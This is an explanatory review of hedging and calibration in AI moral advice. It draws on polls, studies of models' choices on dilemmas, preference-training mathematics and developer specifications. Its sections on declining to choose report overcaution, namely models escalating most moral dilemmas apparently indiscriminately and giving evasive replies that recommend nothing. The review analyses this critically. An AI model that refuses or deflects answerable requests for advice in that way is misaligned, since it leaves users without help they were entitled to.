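# Uncertainty in AI moral advice: how users judge hedging and whether it helps them

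## What an AI expresses when it hedges moral advice

A hedge is wording that signals less than full confidence in a claim, such as "probably" or "I'm not sure, but". A chatbot asked for moral advice may tell the user flatly to keep a promise, give the same advice with "I'm not sure" in front of it, or set out both sides without recommending either. Hedges may change how much users like the advice and how well they think about their problem afterwards, but improving one need not improve the other. There seems to be no experiment yet in which people received the same moral advice from an AI with only the hedging varied, so the evidence comes from studies of human advisors, of AI answers to factual questions, and of AI moral advice that varied something other than hedging.

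Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are programs that learn from a vast amount of text to predict which words are likely to come next. Developers usually train them further on people's preferences between answers. When someone types in a dilemma, the model builds its whole reply, including any hedge, piece by piece through the same sort of prediction. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) say that the advice rests on statistical likelihoods in language and on no commitment to truth at all. That view is severe, but even on a milder one it is an open question what a model's "I'm not sure" reports, if anything, whereas the same words from a friend normally report a state of mind.

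### How many people ask

In the United States, 49% of adults use chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier, according to Pew Research Center figures in TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026). Asking for personal advice is less common but not rare. Christian Daily International's *AI beats family, friends for personal advice among many users* reports a poll of 2,000 people for the Social Market Foundation, a think tank, in which 21% of British adults and 42% of Generation Z adults said they use chatbots for personal guidance. Ipsos' *Nearly one in five give Britons turn to AI for personal advice* puts the British figure at 18%. In the United States, the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University found that 27% of adult internet users have social or emotional interactions with AI. Of that group, 53% said they turn to it for advice on difficult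 situations with other people, which is roughly one in seven of all adults online.

None of these polls asked specifically about morality. Narrower questions find lower rates of use. WFAE's *A surprising number of Americans use AI for spiritual reasons* (2026) describes an August 2026 poll in which 11% of American AI users said they had sought spiritual guidance from AI, and nearly seven in ten said they never would.

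Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) began with a million real conversations with Claude, the company's AI, from March and April 2026. Filtering for unique users left 639,000, and an automatic classifier identified about 38,000 of those (6%) in which people asked what they themselves should do. Ethics was one of nine topics. Health, career, relationships and personal finance made up 76% of these conversations, and ethics shared the rest with parenting, law, spirituality and personal development. But the classifier filed each conversation under its most prominent topic. A conversation about whether to break a promise over money might well count under finance, and one about whether to leave a sick partner would probably count under relationships. So the ethics category must leave out a good deal of moral advice, and it's hard to guess how much.

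In *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, Zheng, Law and colleagues asked 695 Americans in 2025 how often they seek moral advice from an AI chatbot. Their analysis focuses more on who asks than on how many do. People who pray and attend services more often also ask chatbots more often (the correlations were 0.31 and 0.33 in two samples), mostly because they seek moral advice from many sources. They seem to consult chatbots in addition to friends and family, so a hedged reply that leaves the question open is less of a problem for them.

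### What the system may be unsure of

In one case from the experiments of Landes and colleagues, someone agrees to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then discovers that it would sell for $300 online. What should they do?

Factual uncertainty means not knowing the facts of a case or the consequences of an action. Here, nobody knows yet whether the online buyer will pay or whether the uncle will feel hurt, and both matter to the decision. The advice that Landes and colleagues showed their participants, written by a language model on request, handles this uncertainty rather casually. The text in favour of selling online includes a hedged prediction, that the uncle "will likely understand", but the text in favour of keeping the promise includes an unhedged one, that his gratitude will bring the seller more joy than the money could. Neither prediction was based on any information about the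 uncle beyond the bare story.

The user knows other facts but hasn't mentioned them, such as whether the uncle has already turned down another laptop, whether the seller needs the $100 for rent, and whether the promise was firm or more of a "sure, probably". A chatbot hears one side of a story, and often little of that, so Anthropic warns against very confident verdicts on one-sided accounts, such as agreeing that a user's partner is "definitely gaslighting" them. The chatbot can easily resolve this kind of doubt by asking the user, unlike doubt about the future.

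Now suppose all the facts are known. The online buyer is real, the uncle would mind for about a day, and the extra money would go on something pleasant but unnecessary. People could still disagree about what the seller should do, because they disagree about how much a casual promise within a family weighs against $100. This is moral uncertainty, which means not knowing which moral considerations are right, or how much each should count, even when the facts are known. Vox's *Please don’t turn to ChatGPT for moral advice. Yet* illustrates it with the trolley problem, in which one can save five people by sacrificing one. Utilitarians, who judge actions by their consequences, say to sacrifice the one, while deontologists, who judge actions by duties, say not to. Centuries of argument haven't produced a consensus, and more facts about the trolley wouldn't settle the disagreement.

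Moral theories that disagree can still recommend the same action. In the laptop case, a deontologist would tell the seller to keep the promise, and a utilitarian may well agree, judging that an uncle's trust is worth more than $100. An advisor could therefore be very unsure which theory is right and still be fairly sure what to tell the seller.

A reply may also express doubt about the system's own competence as a moral advisor. Vox reports a study in which ChatGPT sometimes endorsed the sacrifice in the trolley problem and sometimes opposed it, with no clear reason for the change. In one of the online discussions in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026), a poster warns that ChatGPT doesn't "offer grounded moral guidance" and only assembles patterns from data. The natural response to a hedge about competence is to ask somebody else, which is easier for some people than for others.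 In Anthropic's conversations, 22% of people mentioned having sought support elsewhere, but others had come to Claude because they couldn't reach or afford a professional.

Depending on what the doubt is about, the seller should ring the uncle, type in a missing detail, think harder about promises, or take the question to a person. Many hedges don't make clear which kind of doubt they express.

### The forms a hedge can take

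The replies below are illustrations and don't come from any real chatbot. They keep the advice the same as far as possible and change the hedge. With no hedge, the advice is:

> Sell the laptop to your uncle for $200. You gave him your word, and an extra $100 isn't a good enough reason to break it.

The simplest change is to add first-person doubt:

> I'm not sure, but I think you should sell the laptop to your uncle for $200. You gave him your word, and an extra $100 isn't a good enough reason to break it.

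The seller learns that there is some doubt, but not what it is about. It could be about the uncle's feelings, the missing details, the weight of promises or the chatbot's competence. The second sentence is just as firm as before, so the seller has to guess whether the doubt applies to the reason or only to the verdict.

An impersonal hedge moves the doubt from the advisor to the question:

> It's unclear what the right choice is, but the better one seems to be to sell the laptop to your uncle for $200. You gave him your word, and an extra $100 isn't a good enough reason to break it.

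A reader could easily take this to mean that any advisor would be just as uncertain. That impression may be fair if the doubt is about how much promises matter, but it's misleading if the chatbot merely lacks a detail that the seller could supply in a few words.

A number is more exact about strength:

> I'm about 75% confident that you should sell the laptop to your uncle for $200. You gave him your word, and an extra $100 isn't a good enough reason to break it.

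The seller can now tell this reply from one that says 55%, whereas "probably" might cover both. It is less clear what the 75% refers to. If the AI were predicting that the uncle will be upset, we could collect many such predictions and count how often they came true. We have no obvious way to do that for "you should", so calibration (the match between stated confidence and how often claims made with that confidence are right) is hard to apply to moral advice. The seller might even read the figure as the share of people who would agree.

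Another option is to keep the recommendation firm and attach a reservation:

> Sell the laptop to your uncle for $200. You gave him your word, and an extra $100 isn't a good enough reason to break it. I'd think again if you need the money for something urgent, like rent.

Here the seller learns what the advice depends on and can quickly check it. The reply is less clear about how strong the doubt is, since "I'd think again" might mean reversing the advice or only pausing. It also covers just one condition.

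A list of perspectives shows where people disagree:

> Some people think a promise binds you even when a better offer turns up. Others would ask what the extra $100 would do for you and how much your uncle would mind. On balance, sell the laptop to your uncle for $200.

This makes it clear that at least part of the doubt is moral. But "on balance" leaves out the reasoning that leads from the two views to the verdict, which the seller might have learned most from.

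Take away the last sentence and the reply becomes a case of non-commitment, meaning that it gives no recommendation:

> Some people think a promise binds you even when a better offer turns up. Others would ask what the extra $100 would do for you and how much your uncle would mind. Only you can decide which matters more.

An advisor may avoid committing to an answer for reasons other than uncertainty. A human advisor can be quite sure what you should do but keep quiet out of tact, and a developer can train a chatbot to hold back on moral questions regardless of what the model would otherwise have produced. The person asking can't tell whether a noncommittal answer reflects uncertainty or a decision to withhold judgment.

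Some of these forms change more than the expressed confidence. "I'm not sure, but" changes only that, while the reservation also brings in the rent, the list of perspectives adds arguments, and non-commitment removes the advice itself. If users preferred the reservation to plain first-person doubt, they might just like the extra consideration, and if they disliked non-commitment, they might just be annoyed at getting no advice. Such preferences would be weak evidence about hedging itself.

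### What it would mean for a reply to help

Perceived helpfulness is how useful or good users say the advice was, usually on a rating scale. Landes and colleagues, for instance, asked participants "How good or bad was the advice about the dilemmas?" and gave them a slider from very bad to very good. Similarly, in the British poll that Christian Daily International reports, 54% of those who ask AI for personal advice found it more helpful than family and friends. Perceived helpfulness is worth knowing, but users could think highly of bad advice.

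Epistemic benefit is a real gain in the user's accuracy, understanding, reasoning or well-placed confidence. A rating can't establish such a gain. That would require a test, such as asking the seller a week later why the promise mattered, or giving them a new dilemma to work through without a chatbot. Users can also make one of these gains without the others. Someone who copies down a correct answer becomes more accurate but understands no more than before.

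That person has deferred, which means adopting a view because the advisor holds it rather than because they see the reasons for it. Landes and colleagues illustrate the difference with two examples. When a physicist tells us that there are more than four phases of matter, we believe it because physicists know about such things. When a friend points out that an expensive mountain bike would be slow and uncomfortable on a flat ride to work, we can see for ourselves that the friend is right. Often people do some of each. Deference is often sensible, since nobody has time to check the physics, but many philosophers think it's worse in morality, partly because someone who only borrows moral conclusions doesn't get better at reaching them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real chatbot conversations, describes an extreme version in which users bring one lifestyle choice after another, ask things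 like "am I doing the right thing", and adopt the AI's standards as their own "without independent moral reasoning".

Overreliance is accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong. It overlaps with deference but differs from it, because a person can defer to a correct answer, and someone who weighs the reasons can still be persuaded by a bad argument. Researchers can measure overreliance easily when they have an answer key. For moral advice they often don't have one, and *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that personal and moral questions may have no single correct answer. In the laptop case, the term applies most clearly when the reply makes a factual prediction. If the seller breaks the promise because a chatbot said the uncle would understand, and the uncle is furious, the seller relied on it too much. If the seller simply accepts the chatbot's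 moral verdict, that is overreliance only if the verdict was wrong, which is in dispute.

A single reply can do well on some of these measures and badly on others. Suppose a seller reads the unhedged advice, feels relieved, gives it top marks and sells to the uncle. If this seller can't explain afterwards why $100 isn't a good enough reason, the epistemic benefit is small even if the advice was right. A second seller finds the non-committal reply irritating and rates it two out of ten, but later realises that the uncle's reaction was the real worry and phones him. This seller benefited from the reply despite rating it low. A low rating doesn't show that a reply helped, though. A third seller, who has already spent an evening weighing the promise against the money, gains nothing from a reply that just lists the two, and is right to rate it low. The reply with the reservation about rent might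 please its reader and also teach them something about when other considerations outweigh a promise, but the hedge has no effect if they stop reading after the first sentence.

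## Why AI systems sound sure or unsure on moral questions

### How often models decline to choose

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) compares how people and language models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, chose which of two patients should get the only available donor kidney. Both groups judged the same 14 pairs of patients, who differed in age, drinking, number of dependents, or several of these at once. In one pair, both patients were 32 and had two drinks a day before their diagnosis, but one had one child to support and the other had two. People and models were told that the patient who didn't get the kidney would probably die within a year.

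At first, people and models could choose only between the two patients. About 17% of people's answers went to the less popular patient. The researchers ran each model through the pairs 60 times, and only 0.2% to 6.3% of a model's answers departed from its usual choice. People can disagree without any of them being in doubt, and asking one model 60 times is more like asking one person 60 times than like asking 60 people, so this difference doesn't show that people are less sure than models. Dickerson and colleagues defend the comparison because a single system may answer many queries, so the spread of its answers matters. That's a fair point if the worry is that everybody gets the same verdict on a disputed question, but the spread is a poor measure of doubt.

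The researchers then added the option "Flip a coin", which let respondents decline to choose. People used it across most of the pairs, while the models hardly used it. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more often than the other models, but much less often than people did.

Perhaps the models avoided the coin because it implies a lottery. A person may choose the coin because they are certain that a lottery is the fair way to allocate a kidney, or reject it as callous even though they are unsure who should get the kidney. So the researchers tried four other wordings that don't mention a lottery: "Both patients deserve the kidney", "Neither patient deserves the kidney", "Both patients are too similar" and "I need more information", which expresses factual uncertainty. The models still rarely declined to choose, although the wording made some difference to Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

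The set-up explains a little of this. Each model could see its earlier answers, which may have encouraged it to keep answering the same way. Without that history, three models chose the coin slightly more often, and Gemini 1.5 Pro chose it every time for two of the pairs that differed only in drinking.

These models are now old, and results from 2026 studies are less uniform. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models which of two values matters more, drawing from a list of 16 that includes truthfulness, privacy and justice. When the options included "Equal Preference" and "Depends", the models chose one of those two between 48% and 100% of the time. The models differed much more on concrete dilemmas. Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 mostly picked a side, while some small Mistral models stayed neutral nearly every time. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) used dilemmas from the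 Moral Machine, a project about whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash, and let models escalate the decision instead of making it. They escalated in 68% to 100% of cases.

The models differ, but the answer options probably also help explain why models hold back so often here and so rarely over kidneys. "Depends" is easy to defend when the question is whether truthfulness matters more than privacy, because it usually does depend. A model could also escalate anything that looks like a famous ethical dilemma without weighing the particular case. *Act or Escalate?* treats the high escalation rates as a sign that models recognise the dilemmas as uncertain. But the rates hardly changed when the researchers added a hint relevant to the decision, which we would also expect if models were escalating indiscriminately.

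When models have to choose, newer ones are more decisive than those of 2023. Sauter and Schirmer's *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) tested 22 models on 302 deliberately ambiguous dilemmas that set a moral rule against a reason to break it, such as whether to kill a gang leader to save hostages. The researchers posed each dilemma 60 times, varying the form of the question and the order of the options. Earlier work had found models close to an even split on such dilemmas, but most developers' newer releases tended to choose the rule-breaking action less than a quarter of the time. But models typically became 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule when the researchers spelled out the benefits of breaking it, described the victims' suffering vividly or made the victims family members.

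A model can therefore be decisive under one format and neutral under another, and Mahajan and colleagues give some reason to take the neutral answers seriously. They ranked each model's values from its abstract comparisons and checked the ranking against its forced choices in dilemmas. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, the correlation was about 0.2 when the model also had to choose in the abstract comparisons, and about 0.7 when it could answer "Depends" or "Equal Preference" there and the researchers dropped those answers. This suggests that many of its forced answers to the abstract comparisons were close to arbitrary, although they looked as definite as the rest.

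Models don't always express uncertainty when given the option, even on questions that aren't about morality. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) tested questions about preferences that the given information doesn't settle. Models often made an assumption, such as completing a partial ranking in alphabetical order. An explicit option to express uncertainty prevented this in some settings but not others. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) replaced the correct answer in clinical questions with the option "insufficient information." The best model, GPT-4o, chose that option only 38% of the time.

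All of these tests have the model choose from a fixed list of answers, so they measure how often it doesn't commit to one. But a user who asks a chatbot for moral advice gets several sentences back, which can include both a recommendation and a hedge. The most detailed evidence on hedging in written answers comes from factual questions.

### How training on preferences removes or adds hedges

In 2023, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues asked nine models from the GPT, Llama 2 and Claude families 284 multiple-choice questions (*Relying on the Unreliable*, 2024). With a plain prompt, at most about 5% of the answers included any wording about confidence. When the researchers asked for such wording or for step-by-step reasoning, 20% of answers expressed certainty and 14% expressed doubt. Of the answers expressing certainty, 47% were wrong.

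Zhou and colleagues trace this pattern to training on human preferences. A developer starts with a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and usually fine-tunes it on examples of good replies. The developer then trains the model on human preferences in three steps.

1. People compare answers. A rater sees two replies to the same question, say the firm laptop advice ("Sell the laptop to your uncle for $200") and the same advice with "I'm not sure, but I think" in front, and marks the better one. The rater may have no view about hedging in general and may simply find one reply clearer.

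2. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict these choices. It gives each reply a score, and the difference between two scores stands for how often raters would prefer one to the other. In the usual formula, the difference is the natural logarithm of the odds. If raters choose the firm reply 55% of the time, it should score about 0.2 points higher, since ln(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.2.

3. The developer adjusts the chatbot so that replies with higher scores become more likely. A penalty stops it from drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. In the textbook version, the best trade-off multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(score/β) and then rescales, where β is the strength of the penalty.

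Suppose the chatbot originally produced the firm and the hedged reply equally often, and β is 0.1. A gap of 0.2 points then multiplies the odds of the firm reply by e², or about 7.4, so the chatbot gives it 88% of the time. These numbers are invented and real training only approximates the formula, but the example shows how a slight preference among raters can become a strong tendency in the chatbot. If raters instead chose the hedged reply 55% of the time, perhaps because their instructions asked for balance, the chatbot would hedge 88% of the time.

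Zhou and colleagues compared three related GPT-3 models: a base model, one fine-tuned on examples, and one that also had preference training. The first two produced more expressions of doubt than of certainty, while the third produced more of certainty. Llama 2 showed a similar reversal between its base and chat models, but the chat models had both kinds of training, so that comparison can't show which kind caused the change.

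The researchers then tested an open-source reward model with questions about capital cities. Each reply was only an opening phrase, such as "I think it's", with no city. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, expressions of certainty 0.82 and expressions of doubt −1.86. Under the formula in step 2, the gap between plain and doubtful openings would mean that raters almost always prefer the plain one. Because the replies contained no answer to judge, the scores must mostly reflect the phrasing. The penalty for doubt could easily spread from trivia to moral advice, where doubt may be reasonable.

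The raters' choices were much less lopsided than that. In the datasets behind this reward model, expressions of doubt appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%). Raters therefore seem to have preferred plain statements to expressions of either doubt or certainty.

Zhou and colleagues call this a human bias against uncertainty, but "bias" may be too strong. In their test of the nine models, answers that expressed doubt were right 32% of the time, compared with 53% for answers that expressed certainty. If hedged texts in the preference data were also worse on average, raters could reject them for good reasons, and the reward model would still learn to score hedging lower. A test for bias would need raters to compare texts that differ only in hedging. Zhou and colleagues suggest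 adding more varied expressions of confidence to preference data and training annotators to notice how they react to doubt, which makes sense whether or not raters are biased.

It is unclear how far the finding applies to later models and to moral questions. Mahajan and colleagues found high rates of neutrality, which shows that training doesn't eliminate non-commitment in every case. Preference training could explain why Sauter and Schirmer found newer models decisive, but so could many other changes between 2023 and 2026. Neither study compared a model before and after preference training, so neither shows what effect that training had.

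Dickerson and colleagues compared models before and after a different kind of training. They fine-tuned four open models on 3,960 kidney decisions by 132 people, some of whom had chosen to flip a coin. None of the models expressed indecision before the training, but a substantial share of their answers did afterwards. Over 60% of those indecisive answers were in cases where the person had made a definite choice, and the models failed to express indecision in more than three quarters of the cases where the person hadn't. A developer can evidently make a model hedge more without making it hedge in the right cases. This may be partly because individuals are hard to predict. A simple decision tree matched people's answers, including coin flips, 64% of the time, and the best fine-tuned language model matched them 66% of the time.

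### Whether grading for accuracy rewards guessing

Overconfidence may come from how developers grade models as well as from raters' tastes. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that this grading encourages guessing, much as some school exams do. Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing scores higher on average than "I don't know" whenever p is above zero. A developer who selects models by such scores will favour those that always answer.

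Their remedy is to penalise errors. The grader sets a confidence threshold t, tells the model what it is, and deducts t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A right answer earns one point and "I don't know" earns zero. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, the expected score from answering is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is positive only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points. If the model is 60% sure, its expected score from answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it does better to say "I don't know".

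The argument needs an answer key, which moral advice usually lacks, so there is no agreed p and no obvious way to set the penalty for a mistake. A developer could use a substitute, however. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), for example, compares models' decisions on 100 dilemmas with human votes and finds that they match people's quick, intuitive votes between 62% and 88% of the time. If a developer trained a model to maximise such a score, and "it depends" counted as a miss, the incentive to guess would return in full. The model would do best by always naming the likely majority view, however narrow the majority.

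Human raters create a weaker incentive to sound sure, and could even reward hedging. "I don't know" scores zero on a factual exam, but a rater can like a reply that takes no side, and might well prefer one on a question such as abortion. Because the reward for hedging depends on the rater, the argument from exams doesn't show that training must make moral advice overconfident.

A model that has learned from millions of gradable questions to always produce an answer might also do so when someone asks whether to leave a sick partner. This is a little more plausible given a finding by Kirichenko and colleagues, cited in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, that fine-tuning models for reasoning can make them worse at abstaining when they should. Much of that training rewards correct final answers, so the result is roughly what Kalai and colleagues would predict.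 But the finding doesn't cover moral advice, and Sauter and Schirmer found only marginal differences in models' moral choices when they switched reasoning on.

### What developers ask for in writing

Developers also write down how their models should behave, rather than relying entirely on raters' tastes. Anthropic's constitution for Claude describes the character and conduct the company wants from it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's "formal framework for model behavior". Documents like these can affect training by changing which replies count as better.

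Both companies ask for honesty about doubt. Anthropic wants Claude to show judgment in real decisions, "including in the context of moral uncertainty and disagreement". One passage of Claude's constitution mentions trying to have "calibrated uncertainty across ethical and metaethical positions". Metaethical positions are views about what morality is, such as whether there are moral facts at all. The essayist rickmossart quotes this passage in *Hurtling Forward, Anthropic Views Ethics as an 'Ongoing Inquiry'*, but would have liked firmer guidance. *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, by the blogger thezvi, lists "Calibrated" among the constitution's standards of honesty.

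OpenAI's instruction is plainer. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by thezvi, lists the rules in the 2025 edition of the Model Spec. They include "Express uncertainty" and advice to state assumptions and ask clarifying questions when appropriate. The listed wording doesn't separate moral from factual uncertainty, whereas Anthropic's passage is explicitly about ethics.

Anthropic's constitution and the Model Spec have fairly similar policies on taking sides. The constitution calls for "professional reticence" on contested political and social questions, according to the legal-affairs site Lawfare, so Claude should present balanced perspectives and not advocate. The corresponding rule in the Model Spec is "Assume an objective point of view", and another rule lets the model present views from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion. Under either policy, a user who asks whether abortion is wrong should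 expect a summary of positions without a verdict.

It is less clear how a chatbot should handle private dilemmas. People disagree on the moral question of whether to keep a promise to an uncle, but it isn't much of a political or social controversy. Anthropic's reticence, as Lawfare describes it, doesn't obviously cover such questions, and a chatbot with "skill" and "judgment" might be expected to recommend something. An objective point of view could mean recommending nothing or giving the advice that best fits the facts and the user's own aims.

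That leaves room for evasive answers, although both documents discourage them to some extent. The constitution's honesty standards include being forthright, which is hard to reconcile with giving two lists of considerations and withholding a useful assessment. The Model Spec's guideline that "No topic is off limits", with exceptions for its safety rules, discourages the bluntest kind of evasion, which is refusing to discuss a subject. A reply that discusses the promise at length and recommends nothing would still comply.

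Written rules are also poor evidence of what models do. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* reports preliminary tests in which models followed the Spec significantly better than the company's best system of the previous May, with "significant room for growth". These were the company's own tests and covered the Spec as a whole, so they don't measure how often its models express uncertainty on moral questions. Mahajan and colleagues cite research showing that such principles contain gaps and conflicts, which leave much to be decided by raters and training methods. They also cite research showing that models trained on the same specification can behave differently.

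Their own experiment shows that models can fail to follow written values closely. They added each model's ranking of the 16 values to its instructions and gave it the dilemmas again, which should have made its choices match the ranking better. The match improved modestly for a few small models but got worse for many others, and consistently so for the Claude models tested. Instructions in a prompt influence a model much less than training does, so a constitution may well have more effect than these instructions did. But a rule about calibrated uncertainty is harder to follow than a ranked list, and nobody can tell from the rule alone how sure the chatbot will sound about the laptop.

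## When a moral hedge is accurate

### Scoring a stated confidence

If a chatbot says it is 75% confident that the seller should keep the promise, is 75% the right figure? We can check such figures for predictions. Suppose a weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on a hundred days. If it rains on about 70 of them, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level. We learn very little from a single day, because a 70% chance of rain is compatible with both rain and dry weather.

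Researchers who study language models often report the expected calibration error, which Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) define in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* They group a model's answers by confidence, find the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. But a model can do well on this measure even if its confidence is uninformative. If half of a model's answers are right and it gives each one 50% confidence, its error is zero, but the confidence levels don't help users tell which answers to trust.

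The Brier score penalises this as well as miscalibration. For each claim it is

(p − o)²

where p is the stated confidence and o is 1 if the claim turns out to be true and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. The forecaster who says 70% scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry, while someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

Squaring the difference gives the forecaster a reason to state the true probability. Suppose the chance of rain is 70%. If the penalty were just the distance between p and o, the expected penalty would be 0.7(1 − p) + 0.3p = 0.7 − 0.4p, which is lowest when p is 1, so the forecaster would do best to claim that rain is certain. With the square, the expected penalty is 0.21 + (p − 0.7)², which is lowest when the forecaster says 70%.

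We can set o for a prediction by seeing how the uncle reacts, but there is no equally obvious way to set it for "you should keep the promise". In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) go further and call correctness in moral judgment "undefined", though many philosophers would disagree.

### What there is to be right about

Moral realists think there are moral facts that don't depend on what anybody believes, so on their view o exists, although nobody can look it up. A realist might call the 75% accurate if about three quarters of the moral claims the chatbot makes with that confidence are true. Or they might call it accurate if the available arguments justify being 75% confident. We can't directly check how many of the claims are true, but we can at least argue about how much confidence the arguments justify.

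Anti-realists deny that there are such facts, and how they would judge the hedge depends on what they think moral claims do. For a relativist, "you should keep the promise" is true or false relative to the standards of a person or a culture. An accurate hedge would reflect how clearly those standards favour keeping it. If the standards are the seller's own, the chatbot could learn more about them by asking the seller.

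Expressivists think moral claims express attitudes, such as approval, and don't describe facts. On this view, a friend who says "I'm 75% confident" might mean that their attitude is fairly firm but could change on reflection. This reading is hard to apply to a chatbot, which may not have attitudes. Error theorists think moral claims are meant to state facts but are never true, so the only accurate confidence in "you should" would be 0%. An error theorist who still wanted advice would have to read the hedge as being about something else, such as whether the seller will regret the decision.

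Developers can test a chatbot without settling this debate. Almost everyone in it could agree that something is wrong if a chatbot sounds certain and then reverses its advice when the user swaps two words. They would disagree much more about whether a divided public is a reason for doubt.

### Scoring against a panel

One way to fill in o is to ask people. Suppose 100 people consider the laptop case, and 70 say to keep the promise while 30 say to sell online. Pick one of them at random and set o to 1 if that person says to keep it. The chatbot's expected score depends on its stated confidence in keeping the promise:

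| Stated confidence | Score if the person says keep (70%) | Score if the person says sell online (30%) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.2725 |

The chatbot does best by stating 0.70. In this case, near-certainty (0.95) is a worse mistake than favoring neither side (0.50).

These scores measure agreement with the panel, not moral truth. If there is a moral fact and the 70 are right about it, the chatbot that gave 0.95 scores 0.0025 against the truth and beats the one that gave 0.70. If the 30 are right, the 0.95 answer scores 0.9025, the worst of the three. We can't tell from the votes alone which of these is true.

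The scores also depend on how researchers use the votes. If they treat the majority view as the right answer, o is always 1, and a chatbot that gives 0.70 looks underconfident. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) found signs of this problem in educational assessment, not moral judgment. Its annotators were unanimous on 1,887 decisions and split two to one on 213. Measured against the majority, Claude Haiku's expected calibration error was 0.051 on the unanimous decisions and 0.209 on the split ones. The model probably made more mistakes on the split decisions, but some of its apparent miscalibration may have been reasonable doubt.

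A developer could instead train a model to match the split. *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis* (2026) describes a method that rewards a model for stating confidence close to the spread of human judgments. In the laptop case, the model would get the highest reward for stating 70% confidence. That figure would be useful to a seller who wants to know how divided people are, but it could mislead one who takes it as the chance that the advice is right.

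### Experts and the public

It matters who is on the panel. A moral realist might want experts, believing that their agreement is evidence about the moral facts. Even then, a 70–30 split among the experts wouldn't necessarily justify 70% confidence in the majority view.

The share of experts who hold a view isn't the same as the probability that the view is right. Suppose ten experts judge independently, each has a 60% chance of being right, and both sides start out equally likely. A 7–3 split multiplies the odds in favour of the majority view by (0.6/0.4)⁷⁻³ = 1.5⁴, or about 5, so the majority has about an 84% chance of being right. With a hundred such experts and a 70–30 split, the odds would be 1.5⁴⁰, which is more than ten million to one. Real experts don't judge independently, since they read the same books and were often taught by the same people, so these figures are far too high.

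It's also unclear who the experts would be. Moral philosophers know the arguments well, but their verdicts about an uncle's laptop may not be any better than other people's. People disagree even on much easier moral tasks, such as labelling the moral values in a text. *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025) used more than 250,000 of these human annotations and modelled the annotators' disagreement rather than assuming there was a single right label.

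Public opinion is easier to measure, and it can matter to the decision in its own right. The seller may want to know, for example, if most people would think badly of them for breaking the promise. But people can disagree without any of them being in doubt, as discussed with the kidney-allocation study, and they can also agree and be wrong. A chatbot calibrated to public opinion would have confidently defended slavery in societies where most people accepted it.

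The split also depends on how researchers describe the case. The 132 people in Sauter and Schirmer's survey were about 12 percentage points more likely to choose the rule-breaking action when it would help someone close to them than when it would help a stranger. Vivid descriptions of suffering had nearly as large an effect, at 10.5 points. A family tie may be a good reason to change one's mind, but a phrase like "terrified screams" adds little that a reader couldn't already have guessed. A chatbot that matched the public's split under one description could be 10 points off under the other, and it isn't obvious which to use.

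In *Dropouts in Confidence*, Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues (2026) made the most direct attempt to compare models' confidence with public opinion. They gave 32 open models dilemmas in the style of the Moral Machine, varying nine considerations, including how many people would die, how old they were and whether the car had to swerve. They measured confidence from the probabilities each model assigned to its two possible answers, "1" and "2", and ignored any wording about confidence.

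Confidence varied more between models than between considerations. Most Gemma models were confident about nearly everything, while Llama models tended to be less confident. People in the original Moral Machine survey strongly preferred to save more lives but were much more divided about whether the car should swerve or stay on course. Most models were about equally confident on both, which suggests that the models' confidence has little to do with how much people disagree about a question.

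The researchers then applied dropout, which randomly ignores a small share of the connections a model uses to relate words to one another. They measured how far each model's preferences were from the human ones across all nine considerations. With 10% dropout, 24 of the 32 models moved closer to the human preferences, seven moved further away and one did not change. Qwen3-1.7B improved the most, with its distance falling from 1.81 to 1.30. Kwon and colleagues conclude that reducing models' overconfidence can bring their moral decisions closer to human ones.

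Their own measurements make me-too readings of that conclusion risky, because dropout hardly changed how unsure the models were about individual dilemmas.

 

Kwon and colleagues measured uncertainty as entropy, which is 0 when a model is certain of its choice and 1 when it is split evenly. With dropout, the average entropy on a single dilemma stayed about the same, but the entropy of a model's average answer across dilemmas rose. For example, if a model gives "1" a probability of 99% in each of two dilemmas, the entropy is about 0.08 for each dilemma and for the average answer. If it instead gives 99% to "1" in the first and 99% to "2" in the second, the entropy for each dilemma is still about 0.08, but the entropy of the average answer is 1. Dropout therefore seems to have made choices depend more on the dilemma, without making the models less sure of each choice.

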